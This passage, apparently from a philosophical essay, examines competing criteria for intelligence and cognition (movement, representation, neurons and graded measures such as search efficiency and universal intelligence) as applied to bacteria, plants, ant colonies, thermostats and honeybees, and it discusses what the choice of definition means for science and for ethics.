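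Learning is not sufficient either, unless the definition also restricts intelligence to living things. Some household thermostats record when their owner turns the heating up or down and then copy the pattern. In ant colonies, it can be hard to tell whether the individuals or the colony has learned. In 2004 Elizabeth Langridge, Nigel Franks and Ana Sendova-Franks made colonies of rock ants move nest repeatedly, and the colonies became faster at it. Such an improvement could come from what individual ants remember, a change in how they work together, or both.

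### Sensorimotor coordination

Some philosophers use movement to define the lower limit of cognition. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006) propose in *Principles of Minimal Cognition* that an organism has minimal cognition if a mechanism couples its senses to its movements and serves a body that produces its own parts. They wanted to keep Maturana and Varela's connection between life and cognition without treating the two as the same. If everything alive is cognitive, they argue, the concept does not help distinguish a rabbit's cognitive processes from a carrot's.

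Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish between two systems in the same bacterium. Switching on the *lac* operon changes the set of chemical reactions that make up *E. coli*'s metabolism, while swimming up a chemical gradient (chemotaxis) changes the cell's location. Swimming uses energy from metabolism and improves the conditions for it, but movement is not itself a metabolic reaction. They therefore call chemotaxis a "second-order process". In their view, a bacterium that could only switch enzymes would adapt to its surroundings without having minimal cognition.

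They also argue that the same kind of coordination can grow more complex, from a bacterium to a monkey, which gives cognition a plausible evolutionary starting point. They do not suggest that a tumbling cell resembles a person choosing between restaurants. On their account, the process extends beyond the signalling proteins. The cell's rod shape, for instance, helps it keep its heading when water molecules jostle it.

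It is less obvious why movement should matter so much. In *Plants*, Calvo Garzón and Keijzer think the philosopher Hans Jonas gives the best answer. Compared with plant movement, animal movement is faster, covers more ground, and is occasional, variable and reversible. An animal that can see something far away and approach or avoid it can use the layout of its surroundings. On Jonas's view, a root responds only to what reaches it.

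Calvo Garzón and Keijzer then ask whether plants can meet the requirement in another way. Plants clearly have a metabolism to maintain, and they exploit the way resources are spread out in space. The conditions that are difficult for plants to meet are moving freely and reversibly, acting as a unit, and being guided by something other than the present stimulus. Calvo Garzón and Keijzer have good evidence for the last of these. The leaves of the mallow *Lavatera cretica* turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days without sunlight.

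On movement, they point out that a root that meets an obstacle grows sideways along it and now and then tries to turn down again. They admit that a simple wall-following robot does much the same. A root also cannot undo its growth, so most plant behaviour fails the condition of reversible movement as stated. Their better argument is that anyone who insists on the condition has to explain what free movement achieves that growth cannot.

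That is also the best objection to the original proposal. Many bacteria release molecules that collect iron, and fungi release enzymes that digest food outside their bodies. These organisms improve their surroundings without moving, and it is unclear why swimming to a sugar should be cognitive when these activities are not. A defender can reply that movement creates a loop, because what *E. coli* senses next depends on where it has just swum, and its comparisons over time carry information about space only because it moves. But the *lac* operon has a loop too, since more permease brings in more of the sugar that the cell detects. The difference between the two systems is a good reason to count swimming as behaviour, but a weaker reason to call it intelligent, because the swimming cell follows an inherited rule just as the *lac* operon does.

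### Representation

The strictest of these criteria comes from the philosopher Fred Adams. In *Cognition Wars* (2018), he argues that an organism has cognition only if some of its inner states are about the outside world and can be true or false, as beliefs can. He thinks that plants and bacteria have no such states, and that biologists who say these organisms learn or decide are therefore either speaking metaphorically or mistaken.

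In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims uses smoke to explain the distinction behind this. Smoke is a sign of fire, but smoke without a fire is not false. The sentence "water is black and tastes like tar" is false because it gets the meaning of "water" wrong. Adams adds that a belief presents its object in a particular way. A person who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing the air molecules moving faster, since these are the same event, but the person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. For Adams, sensing becomes cognition only when an organism represents the world with concepts in this way.

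The honeybee's waggle dance can misrepresent how far away food is. Bees judge how far they have flown partly by how much scenery moves past their eyes. In 2001 Harald Esch and colleagues trained bees to collect food from a short, narrow tunnel with patterned walls, where the scenery moved past very quickly. The bees then danced as if the food were several times farther away than it was, and the bees that followed the dances searched far beyond the tunnel.

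One could deny even this, since the dance may indicate only how much scenery to fly past, in which case it was accurate. The philosopher Ruth Millikan would answer that what the dance is about depends on what it is for. Bees evolved dancing because it brought their nestmates to food, so the dance is about where the food is, and these dances were false. By the same reasoning, when *E. coli* is in a flask of TMG, the repressor's release is also false, because the repressor evolved to come off the DNA when there is lactose to digest. If a state counts as a representation whenever it can be in error in this sense, bacteria have representations, and Adams's conclusion depends on the further demand for concepts.

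Segundo-Ortin and Calvo think this demand is too strict, because it may exclude every animal except humans. Experiments can partly address this worry. In 2001 Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to choose whichever arm of a maze carried the same sign as the entrance. Bees trained with colours then matched striped patterns, and bees trained with odours matched colours, so they had apparently learned the abstract relation "the same". It is unclear whether this amounts to a concept in Adams's sense, because nobody knows how to test whether a bee is thinking of warmth or of molecules.

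Adams agrees that an organism able to anticipate events sounds cognitive, but denies that *Lavatera* anticipates in the right way, since it presumably has no representations of the future. In another reply to Adams, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that this confuses the question of whether plants anticipate with the question of what mechanism explains it. They argue that assuming anticipation requires representations begs the question against theories of cognition that do without them.

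Segundo-Ortin and Calvo are right about the form of the argument, but their examples do not establish much. The roots of young pea plants grow more in soil where nutrients are increasing than in soil that is richer but not improving. *E. coli* also responds more to changes in nutrient levels than to the levels themselves, and they accept that signalling like that in bacteria might explain the roots' behaviour. They also concede that plants' abilities fall far short of those of western scrub-jays, which store food where they will be hungry the next day.

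Their argument from learning is stronger against Adams's suggestion that what plant scientists call learning is a change in the genes of a lineage, because individual *Mimosa* plants habituate. Their other main example, the conditioning of peas, has been much weaker since Markel failed to replicate it.

Sims objects instead that Adams is wrong about what cognitive scientists study. A baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball keeps a steady position in view, without using concepts or calculating where it will land. Researchers have counted such skills as cognitive for decades. This undermines Adams's appeal to scientific usage, but it does not show that bacteria qualify, because the fielder also has beliefs.

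In *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, Lee thinks arguments like these lead to a stalemate. Lee thinks the strongest case against plant cognition defines cognition as computation over representations whose content is their own. The hands of a clock don't qualify, since they indicate the time only because people use them that way. This definition has two advantages: it comes from a tradition that has been successful in explaining human minds, and it treats cognition as a cause of behaviour. If cognition were simply a kind of clever behaviour, it could not explain that behaviour.

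Lee grants that there is too little evidence that plants compute in this sense. Plant scientists rarely explain plants this way, and some who do confuse a successful computer model of a plant with computation by the plant. Defenders of plant cognition therefore usually turn to a rival theory, such as enactivism, which explains minds through an organism's interaction with its surroundings and does not require representation. But enactivists reject the representational account of human minds too, so the disagreement about plants becomes the old dispute about what human cognition is, which evidence about plants cannot settle.

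Lee avoids the problem by suggesting that researchers ask which abilities associated with cognition an organism has, and how similar the mechanisms are to those in animals, without deciding whether the organism is cognitive. Lee compares this with asking how viruses resemble living things instead of whether they are alive. *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes a related rule. If the best explanation of some human or animal ability relies on a certain way of organising information, and the best explanation of a plant's behaviour relies on a similar one, that is some reason to treat the two alike. An equally good explanation that doesn't rely on such organisation would remove that reason. The abstract applies the rule to the pea plants with two pots, where the shape of the growth curve may provide such an explanation.

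Both proposals are sensible guides for research, but neither defines intelligence. Lee accepts that the piecemeal approach takes the list of cognitive abilities for granted. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare the search for a single mark of cognition to fighting the many-headed Hydra, because every answer has led to further questions of the same kind.

### A nervous system

According to Adee, Taiz holds that true intelligence requires a brain. But the argument Taiz and colleagues published is about consciousness. It relies on work by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who concluded that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have brains complex enough for consciousness. Even if that is correct, it would support Taiz's view of intelligence only if intelligence required consciousness.

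The philosopher Alvaro Moreno and colleagues make a better case for requiring neurons. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, Moreno's group holds that movement in organisms without neurons remains part of metabolism, so a bacterium's swimming amounts to a change in its chemistry. A nervous system carries fast signals that do not depend on the slower reactions that keep the body going, so it can develop its own patterns of activity. For Moreno's group, cognition begins with those patterns. Their criterion excludes bacteria, *Stentor*, plants, slime moulds and even sponges, which are animals without neurons. An ant colony has no nervous system of its own, only those of its individual ants.

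Van Duijn and colleagues object that a requirement for neurons specifies a kind of tissue rather than a function. Unless neurons have almost magical properties, they must matter because of what they do, so anyone who requires them has to specify that function and show that nothing else can perform it. Similarly, a definition of digestion that required a stomach would exclude the Venus flytrap, which digests insects without one.

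Moreno's group specifies a function, independence from metabolism, but *E. coli* seems to have some of it. The cell swims toward higher concentrations of molecules it cannot digest, so its steering depends on its receptors rather than on any metabolic benefit. That makes it hard to describe this movement, chemotaxis, as just a change in chemistry, although the cell's signalling is far simpler than a nervous system's.

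Another possible function of nervous systems is speed. The wound signal in *Arabidopsis* travels about a millimetre per second, so it would need about five minutes to cover 30 centimetres. The fastest nerve fibres in mammals cover that distance in about three milliseconds. Animals that hunt or flee need such speed, but speed is not intelligence, since a difficult problem can also be solved slowly.

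A more promising function of neurons is to form adjustable connections. Neurons can link particular sensors to particular muscles, often through many intermediate cells, and experience can strengthen or weaken individual links. This helps explain how a honeybee can learn to treat a mixture of odours differently from each odour alone. But if neurons matter for this reason, the real criterion is the learning they allow, which researchers can test for directly.

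Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that plants have something equivalent. Plant cells can produce electrical impulses, and in 1926 the Indian physicist J. C. Bose described the vessels in a papaya trunk as a network with many cross-connections. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo suggest, only as a working hypothesis, that such a network could learn if experience changed its connections. Florka replies that passing a signal along is not the same as processing information, and that the electrical activity of plants does not do the computational work of a nervous system. Even Gagliano, in a remark that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo quote, complains that talk of plant neurons forces plants into an animal model and robs them of "their own unique way of doing their thing".

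Requiring a brain is also stricter than requiring neurons. Box jellyfish have a nervous system but no single central brain, and they can apparently learn by association. Requiring only neurons would not exclude the knee jerk. Every organism that has clearly learned by association has neurons, so it is a good hypothesis that neurons are necessary for it. Independent replication of the conditioning of amoebae would refute that hypothesis.

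### The criteria applied to six cases

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict that depends on disputed experiments or a disputed interpretation of them. "Unclear" means the verdict depends on how one reads the criterion. The thermostat is the old-fashioned kind with a metal strip.

| Criterion | *E. coli* | *Stentor* | Pea plant | Ant colony | Thermostat | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
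| Flexible selection among responses | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear* | Probably | No | Yes |
| Habituation | No | Yes | Not shown (probably in *Mimosa**) | Not shown for the group | No | Yes |
| Associative learning | No | Possibly* | Possibly* | Not shown for the group | No | Yes |
| Open-ended associative learning | No | No evidence | No evidence | Not shown for the group | No | Yes, according to Ginsburg and Jablonka |
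| Sensorimotor coordination | Yes | Yes | Unclear: depends on whether growth counts | Yes, if the colony is an organism | No | Yes |
| Representation with concepts | No | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No | Unclear |
| Nervous system | No | No | No | Only in its members | No | Yes |

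## Intelligence as a matter of degree

Each of these criteria sorts organisms into those that pass and those that fail. Chen notes that Carnap distinguished concepts that classify things in this way from concepts that compare or measure them. Carnap's example was the progress from "warm" to "warmer" to "temperature". Once a thermometer shows that a room is at 17 degrees, nobody needs to settle whether the room is warm. Some biologists and computer scientists hope to do the same for intelligence by asking how intelligent an organism is, and at what, instead of whether it is intelligent.

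### An obstacle in the way

Many of them start from a definition of intelligence they credit to William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, more cautiously describe it as "attributed to" James. James wrote of "the fixed end, the varying means" in the opening chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), but he was explaining how to recognise a mind.

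James compared what happens when different things meet an obstacle. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. Bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar. A frog under the same jar also swims straight up at first, but then it explores until it finds a way down and out under the rim.

This test requires more than a useful response, but some lifeless things pass it. A river blocked by a landslide rises until it spills over, then continues towards the sea, though a deep desert basin will stop it for good. Since some things can get past more kinds of obstacle than others, the test is better for comparing degrees of intelligence than for separating intelligent things from unintelligent ones, but the comparison depends on which obstacles the tester chooses.

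James also required that the idea of the goal help to determine what the agent does, which excludes rivers. He remarked that most people thought the useful growth and movements of plants were automatic. Pezzulo and Levin drop James's condition. For them a goal is just a preferred state that a system steers towards, which makes the test usable for cells and tissues but also means that a thermostat passes it.

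The test also does not show whether an organism worked out an alternative itself or inherited it. When physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Some physiologists saw this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord, and James declined to settle the matter. An inherited second reflex that takes over when the first fails would produce the same behavior.

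### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin turn the phrase into a number. They describe a problem by the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that are physically impossible, how it ranks the states, and how many steps ahead it can look. Their measure, search efficiency, compares the organism's search with a blind one:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average time or energy the organism needs to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the average for a random walk with the same moves available. An organism that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means a further tenfold reduction in time or energy.

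One of their examples is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a source of cyclic AMP. The amoeba has to cover a distance L of 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. A blind cell moves randomly, spreading out at a rate D of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, and they estimate its time as L²/D. This gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that the real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times more efficient and gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30.

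Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common formula, L²/2D, would halve the blind cell's time and lower K to between 1.88 and 2.00. They find this small change reassuring. But both formulas estimate how long a blind cell takes to wander 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction. The real amoeba reached a particular place, which would take a blind cell much longer. If the food is a small round patch in the middle of a round dish, a blind cell's average time to reach it is close to (R²/2D) ln(r/a), where R is the radius of the dish, r is the cell's starting distance from the centre of the patch, and a is the radius of the patch. The table assumes a patch 20 micrometres wide and a real amoeba that takes 100 seconds.

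| What the blind cell must do | Average time | K |
|---|---|---|
| Move 100 micrometres, by L²/D | 4 to 6 hours | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| Move 100 micrometres, by L²/2D | 2 to 3 hours | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Find the patch in a dish 2 millimetres wide | 20 to 27 days | 4.2 to 4.4 |
| Find the patch in a dish 2 centimetres wide | 5 to 7 years | 6.2 to 6.4 |

The amoeba does the same thing in every row. Making the dish ten times wider adds two points, although it makes no difference to a cell that can follow the gradient. The 100-second figure is also doubtful. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the amoeba as extending a temporary "foot" of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If each foot moves the cell forward by that length, the journey takes about 500 seconds, and the first row falls to about 1.5.

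Their other example is *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head. In a weak solution of barium chloride, most of the worms lose their heads within three days. By day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate barium, and in these heads the activity of about 2,700 genes has changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed the right combination of ten of them, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all, so K is about 21.

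The worm's response to barium fits the idea of reaching a fixed goal by new means better than the amoeba's behavior does, because the worm's ancestors had probably never encountered so much barium. But its score, K, depends mostly on the assumption that ten genes had to change. With five genes, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6. With two, a blind search would take about 45 days, and K would be 0.1. The calculation also assumes that a partly correct combination does no good. If each correct change helped a little, a blind search would be far quicker because cells could find the changes one at a time.

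Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its baseline, and they reasonably see it as a strength that researchers must state their assumptions to use it. Blocking the genes one by one could help show how many the worm needs, but no experiment could settle whether to call the worm intelligent.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's baseline for blind search is a random walk with no preference among the available moves. *Random foraging and perceived randomness* describes a proposal from 1986 that ants search by a Lévy walk, a random walk that mixes many short steps with a few very long ones, because this finds food more efficiently. If natural selection can improve a random walk, how much of an ant's searching counts as skill depends partly on which random walk is the baseline.

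### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid picking one problem by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game of guessing how coins will land. The agent's score is

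Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−C(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. C(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count most, which rewards agents that try simple explanations first.

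An agent that acts at random scores very low. The chess computer Deep Blue does too, because it is superb in one fairly complicated environment and useless in all others. A crude program that records which actions have worked after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, and a version that remembers two steps back scores higher still. This ranking matches the everyday idea that intelligence is general.

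The main difficulty is that no program can compute C(μ) in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. C(μ) also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language in which environments are described. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But ten extra bits cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion of picking the machine with the fewest states. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any computable agent, however unintelligent, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

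The measure is also hard to apply to organisms because it needs agents that will work for arbitrary rewards. An experimenter can use food to reward a crow for solving almost any puzzle it can see and touch, but it is hard to see how anyone could reward a root for guessing coin tosses. Legg and Hutter suspect that even people might not score especially high, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses.

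### Solving and planning

The evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg separates two abilities. In *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024), solving means reducing uncertainty at each step towards a goal, and planning means choosing a good series of steps. In simplified notation, solving is

S = (1/N) Σ Rₙ (uₙ / ûₙ)

where N is the number of steps, ûₙ is the information available at step n, uₙ is the information that the agent actually gains there, and Rₙ is how much that step contributes to the goal. Planning, P, is the average information available per step on the route taken, divided by the average on the best route. Intelligence combines the two:

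I = S(α + βP), with α + β = 1

Since the solving score S multiplies everything else, an agent that solves nothing scores 0 however well it plans. Suppose that one forager scores 0.8 for solving and 0.75 for planning, while another scores 0.65 and 1. If planning has no weight (β = 0), the first forager scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.65. If planning has full weight (β = 1), the second scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. Hochberg concedes that arbitrary weights are a problem for any definition with several components.

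Hochberg also offers a score that adjusts for difficulty. It multiplies I by C/Q², where C is now the complexity of the goal and Q is the ability one would expect of that agent. An agent with half the expected ability earns four times the score for the same performance. This makes sense for praising a toddler who finishes a hard jigsaw, but it would rank a root above a crow whenever they performed equally well. Hochberg admits that Q may be impossible to estimate for a particular agent.

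### A ball rolling downhill

A ball rolling down a groove in a hillside reaches the bottom efficiently without sensing anything. It covers a groove 100 steps long in 100 steps. A walker that moves up or down at random takes 10,000 steps on average to get 100 steps from where it started. By the method that Chis-Ciure and Levin use for the amoeba, the ball scores log₁₀(10,000/100) = 2, about the same as the amoeba. If the groove is 1,000 steps long, the ball's score rises to 3.

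They cannot easily dismiss this case as a curiosity, since they suggest that the best search amounts to steepest descent on a landscape of free energy. Their best defence is their rule that the blind search must obey the same physical limits as the real one. A ball can't roll uphill, so a blind ball could only roll down and K would be 0, which seems right. But the amoeba's receptors and chemistry are physical too, and if they also count as limits, the amoeba's K falls towards 0 as well. The formula does not determine which physical facts count as limits on the search and which count as the organism's skill.

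One way to draw that line is to ask what supplies the energy for the movement. The hillside gives the ball both its direction and its motion, whereas the gradient gives the amoeba only a direction, and the cell moves using its own energy. Amoebas without the right receptors still crawl, but they cannot follow the gradient. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) makes a related distinction between the transport of information and its use. The energy test excludes balls, rivers and iron filings, but not the solar tracker, whose motor has its own power supply.

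Universal intelligence gives a better account of the ball, which is like an agent that always makes the same move and so earns rewards only where that move is rewarded. Hochberg includes lifeless things at the bottom of the scale. When atoms settle into a crystal, uncertainty about their arrangement falls. Hochberg calls this "physical intelligence" but notes that physical systems do not choose between paths or correct their errors.

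### Searches that the lineage made

Like *E. coli*, the amoeba inherited its way of following a gradient. That method evolved through many generations of trial and error, which K does not count. If K included them, the amoeba's advantage over a blind cell would disappear.

Hochberg counts natural selection itself as a form of intelligence, whose results end up in proteins and cells. This is consistent, but it means crediting the amoeba much as one might credit a printed table of logarithms with the work of the people who calculated it. In Legg and Hutter's view, intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. Dealing with a difficult problem immediately reflects experience, and succeeding eventually by trying a vast number of solutions needs little intelligence. On that account, the amoeba's crawling resembles Deep Blue's chess, because both skills came from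 outside the individual.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a measure that fits this view. The measure compares an individual's gain in competence with the experience, energy, development and time the gain required, and counts the gain only while the individual stays viable. The paper also recommends reporting these amounts separately, so that conclusions do not depend on how researchers weight them. An amoeba that never improves at following gradients would score 0. *Stentor*, which habituates faster the second time, might score above 0. This is probably the closest of the measures to Stenhouse's idea of adaptation within an individual's lifetime. But because it measures learning, the spider *Portia* would score little for picking the right route without training.

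### A root, a swarm and a crow

When two organisms attempt the same problem, the blind-search baseline cancels out, because K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂/τ₁). The better one is the one that reaches the goal with the smaller τ. The comparison of ants and people moving the same T-shaped load was of this kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test for AI systems, similarly counts the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares the result with human performance, which is possible because people and AI systems can attempt the same puzzles.

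The choice of baseline matters a great deal when comparing different problems. Suppose a honeybee swarm always picks the best of five nest sites. A blind chooser, picking at random until it found the best one, would need five tries on average, so the swarm scores log₁₀5, or 0.7. A root that grew straight towards water for 100 steps would score 2, like the ball. In 2010 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a three-stage problem: pull up a string to get a short stick, use the short stick to get a longer one, and use the longer one to reach food. Crows that had practised the separate actions, but never in this order, solved it on the first try. If a blind crow chose among ten actions at each stage, it would get all three right once in 1,000 attempts on average, so the real crows score 3. If the calculation counted individual muscle movements instead of actions, their score could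 easily pass the flatworm's 21.

By these numbers, the swarm ranks below a rolling ball, and the crow ranks either just above the root or far above the worm. Brody and Trewavas suggest a measure they could all share, the amount of information an organism processes for the energy it uses. But an organism can process information efficiently and still respond badly.

A single scale of intelligence works fairly well for people because, as Legg and Hutter recount, those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern led Spearman to propose "g". Nobody has found a similar pattern across roots, swarms and crows, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since they cannot take one another's tests. Thermometers give a usable scale partly because mercury and gas thermometers broadly agree about which of two things is hotter, whereas measures of intelligence disagree even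 about a ball.

Some who favour degrees accept this. Pezzulo and Levin describe an organism by its "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the goals it can pursue, and by other dimensions such as the variety of means it can use. They note that these need not vary together, since a honeybee may navigate over long distances but have little grasp of the distant past or future. Hochberg doubts that ranking the intelligence of very different organisms means much, because each has its own range of goals. At most, a partial ranking seems possible, in which a crow is more intelligent than a pigeon if it does better on most of the problems both can attempt, but is neither above nor below a swarm.

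Treating intelligence as a matter of degree therefore answers only part of the triviality argument. Even if every organism is intelligent, researchers can still find out which of two species solves a given problem more efficiently, and the answer will vary. But that comparison relies mainly on measured performance, and the old dispute becomes one about where the scale starts. If zero means doing no better than chance, the solar tracker scores above zero, and perhaps the ball does too. If it means no improvement with experience, *E. coli* following a gradient scores zero.

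## What the choice of definition changes in science and in ethics

If the score of *E. coli* depends on where the scale starts, the dispute over its intelligence is partly about a word. Trewavas and Taiz agree that a flytrap shuts after two touches, and no further experiment would settle whether to call that intelligent. But people write definitions for different purposes, and the relevant evidence depends on the purpose.

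### Usage, stipulation and real kinds

Dictionary compilers try to record how people use a word, and the broad definition poorly matches how the general public uses "intelligence". Specialists may use the word differently. In a 2019 online questionnaire reported in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, 69 per cent of 123 plant researchers and graduate students said that plants are intelligent, 20 per cent said that they are not, and 12 per cent said that it depends on the definition. This is weak evidence even about specialists, because only about a tenth of those invited by email took part, and they read a short essay on plant intelligence before they answered.

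Familiarity with the idea of plant intelligence made no significant difference to respondents' opinions, but their wider beliefs did. When they rated examples of plant behaviour, 12 of the 46 respondents who thought that singing or talking to a plant has no effect on it leaned towards plant intelligence, compared with 41 of the 54 who disagreed. About a third of respondents also called a behaviour intelligent in an animal but not a comparable one in a plant. Some of them may have been biased, though the examples were not perfectly matched.

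A scientist can also stipulate a meaning. In physics, a person who holds a heavy box motionless does no "work" on it, even if their arms get tired. A stipulation cannot be false, but it can be inconsistent, useless or misleading. If Trewavas's definition is a stipulation, "plants are intelligent" is true, but it adds nothing to what botanists already knew about growth, and readers may still take "intelligent" in its everyday sense.

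Other definitions are meant to pick out a real kind, a group whose members share something that explains their other similarities. Chemists define gold by its atomic number, so people who took iron pyrite for gold were mistaken. Sometimes the kind turns out not to exist. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that "jade" covers two minerals. If intelligence in the broad sense is a real kind, discoveries about memory in *Stentor* should help to predict how memory works in a honeybee. If it is more like jade, they may not. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that cognitive science as it stands cannot supply conditions that all cases of cognition meet and nothing else does.

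Figdor (2023), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition*, also distinguishes three frameworks for looking for a real kind. One uses human thought as the standard. The "cybernetic" framework counts any system that processes information to steer itself towards a goal as cognitive, whatever it is made of. The third treats a mental ability like any other evolved trait. Biologists regard a bat's wing and a monkey's arm as versions of one trait, the forelimb, because of where they sit in the body and how they develop in the embryo. Reasoning might similarly be one trait that takes different forms in several species.

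Figdor points out that work on cognition in bacteria and plants mostly uses the cybernetic framework, with survival and reproduction as the goals. This helps explain why thermostats and solar trackers are so hard to exclude from the broad definition. Most of the definition's content comes from control engineering, where ancestry is irrelevant, although its defenders present it as a biological idea.

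### Starting from a definition or from evolution

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims contrast two ways of finding out where cognition begins. In the definition-first approach, a philosopher proposes a condition, such as representation, and then checks which organisms meet it. In the evolutionary approach, researchers take abilities that psychologists already study, such as memory and decision making, and ask how far back in the tree of life they can find similar ones. They still need definitions, but only provisional ones.

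Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims take the study of development as their model. Biologists have never agreed on what development is. Some restrict it to the growth of an adult body in five groups: animals, plants, fungi, and red and brown algae. Others include the changes that any organism goes through during its life, so that a bacterium develops too. The question seemed pressing in the 1950s, when embryology was turning into developmental biology, but it drew less attention as experiments multiplied. Both views survive and guide different research. The wider one led a group to study a *Bacillus subtilis* biofilm as if it were an embryo and to conclude that its formation is true development. Biologists also speak of development in both plants and animals, although many-celled bodies evolved separately in the two. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims see no reason why cognition could not also have evolved more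 than once.

The comparison supports their advice not to wait for a definition, but it is weaker in one respect, which they partly acknowledge. The "toolkit" that transformed the study of development was a set of genes. *Hox* genes contain a recognisable stretch of 180 DNA letters, so biologists could find them in a fly and a mouse without agreeing on what development is. The toolkit of basal cognition is a list of abilities. Biologists must decide what counts as memory before they can look for it in a slime mould, and that brings back some of the dispute about definitions. The word "cognition" also seems to matter more than "development", because people who hear that a biofilm develops do not usually wonder whether it has feelings.

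Sceptics object that describing two organisms with the same word or model does not show that they share an ability. According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, Figdor argues that the same feedback model can fit a bacterium and an animal while leaving out how their behaviours are related. For example, one form of equation describes both the slime mould's tubes and the ants' trails, but a tube wall and a chemical on the ground have nothing else important in common. Ignacio Loy and colleagues similarly doubt whether "learning" means the same thing without neurons.

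Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims answer Loy's group by asking how much more similar a slime mould's habituation would have to be to a rat's, which is a good reply as far as behaviour goes. They answer Figdor that such models are simplified demonstrations of what is possible, and that other methods, such as comparing genomes, have to establish the evolutionary links. That is reasonable, but it concedes Figdor's point, because the models then give no evidence that a particular organism has cognition.

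### A question it prompted and a confusion it caused

The broad vocabulary has led researchers to ask at least one good question, how a cell stores a memory without synapses. Neuroscientists had long concentrated on changes in the strength of connections between neurons. Describing *Stentor* and *Physarum* as habituating gave researchers a reason to look for a different store inside the cell and to ask whether neurons use it too. They discovered the unexpected effect of protein-blocking drugs on *Stentor* through this kind of comparison. As with *Mimosa*, though, the useful terms were "memory" and "habituation", not "intelligence".

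The vocabulary has also led people to confuse what a behaviour is for with what causes it. In *Plant Sentience*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), two leading defenders of plant cognition, described a climbing bean shoot that misses a pole, straightens out and "tries again". They took this as a sign that the plant controls its movement to reach a goal. In a reply, *Plant sentience*, ten Cate (2023), a biologist who studies animal behaviour, objects that this explains a movement by its benefit.

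ten Cate's comparison is a classic study of black-headed gulls by Niko Tinbergen and colleagues from 1962. After a chick hatches, the parent carries the empty shell away from the nest. The white inside of the shell attracts predators, so removing it protects the brood. But that did not tell Tinbergen's group what makes a gull pick up a shell. To find out, they varied the colour, size and shape of objects in the nest and recorded which ones the gulls removed. A gull need not know anything about predators. In the same way, an account of the bean would say which signals the shoot detects and how they change its growth.

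ten Cate does not mind calling the bean's responses cognitive in a broad sense, but thinks that "decision" and "choice" suggest more than the evidence supports, where "response" would often do. This seems right, although careful authors can avoid the mistake, as those who studied how pea roots respond to risk did.

### From intelligence to sentience

The definition might matter more outside science. People often treat intelligence as a reason to treat an animal well, and an argument about plants could go like this:

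1. Plants are intelligent.
2. Intelligence is evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel.
3. Sentient beings matter morally.
4. Therefore, there is some reason to think that plants matter morally.

The argument works only if "intelligent" means the same thing in the first two premises. In the broad sense, the first premise is true, but then the second must also apply to bacterial spores, and few people would take a spore's response to nutrients as much of a sign of feeling. The second premise is more plausible if intelligence means something demanding, such as the open-ended learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka link to consciousness, but no plant has shown that kind of learning. Even the researchers in the 2019 questionnaire did not move easily from intelligence to feeling, as only 36 of 119 gave some form of yes when asked whether plants can be subjectively aware.

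Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that scientists leave plants out of discussions of sentience because they wrongly believe plant behaviour is hardwired and inflexible, and because they underrate the electrical signals in plants. They answer the first point with evidence of flexible behaviour, and the second by comparing a plant's vascular system, the vessels that carry water and sugar, with a nervous system. They also note that anaesthetics stop plants from responding, and suggest that the drugs might be switching off awareness. They conclude only that researchers should investigate sentience as rigorously in plants as they do in animals.

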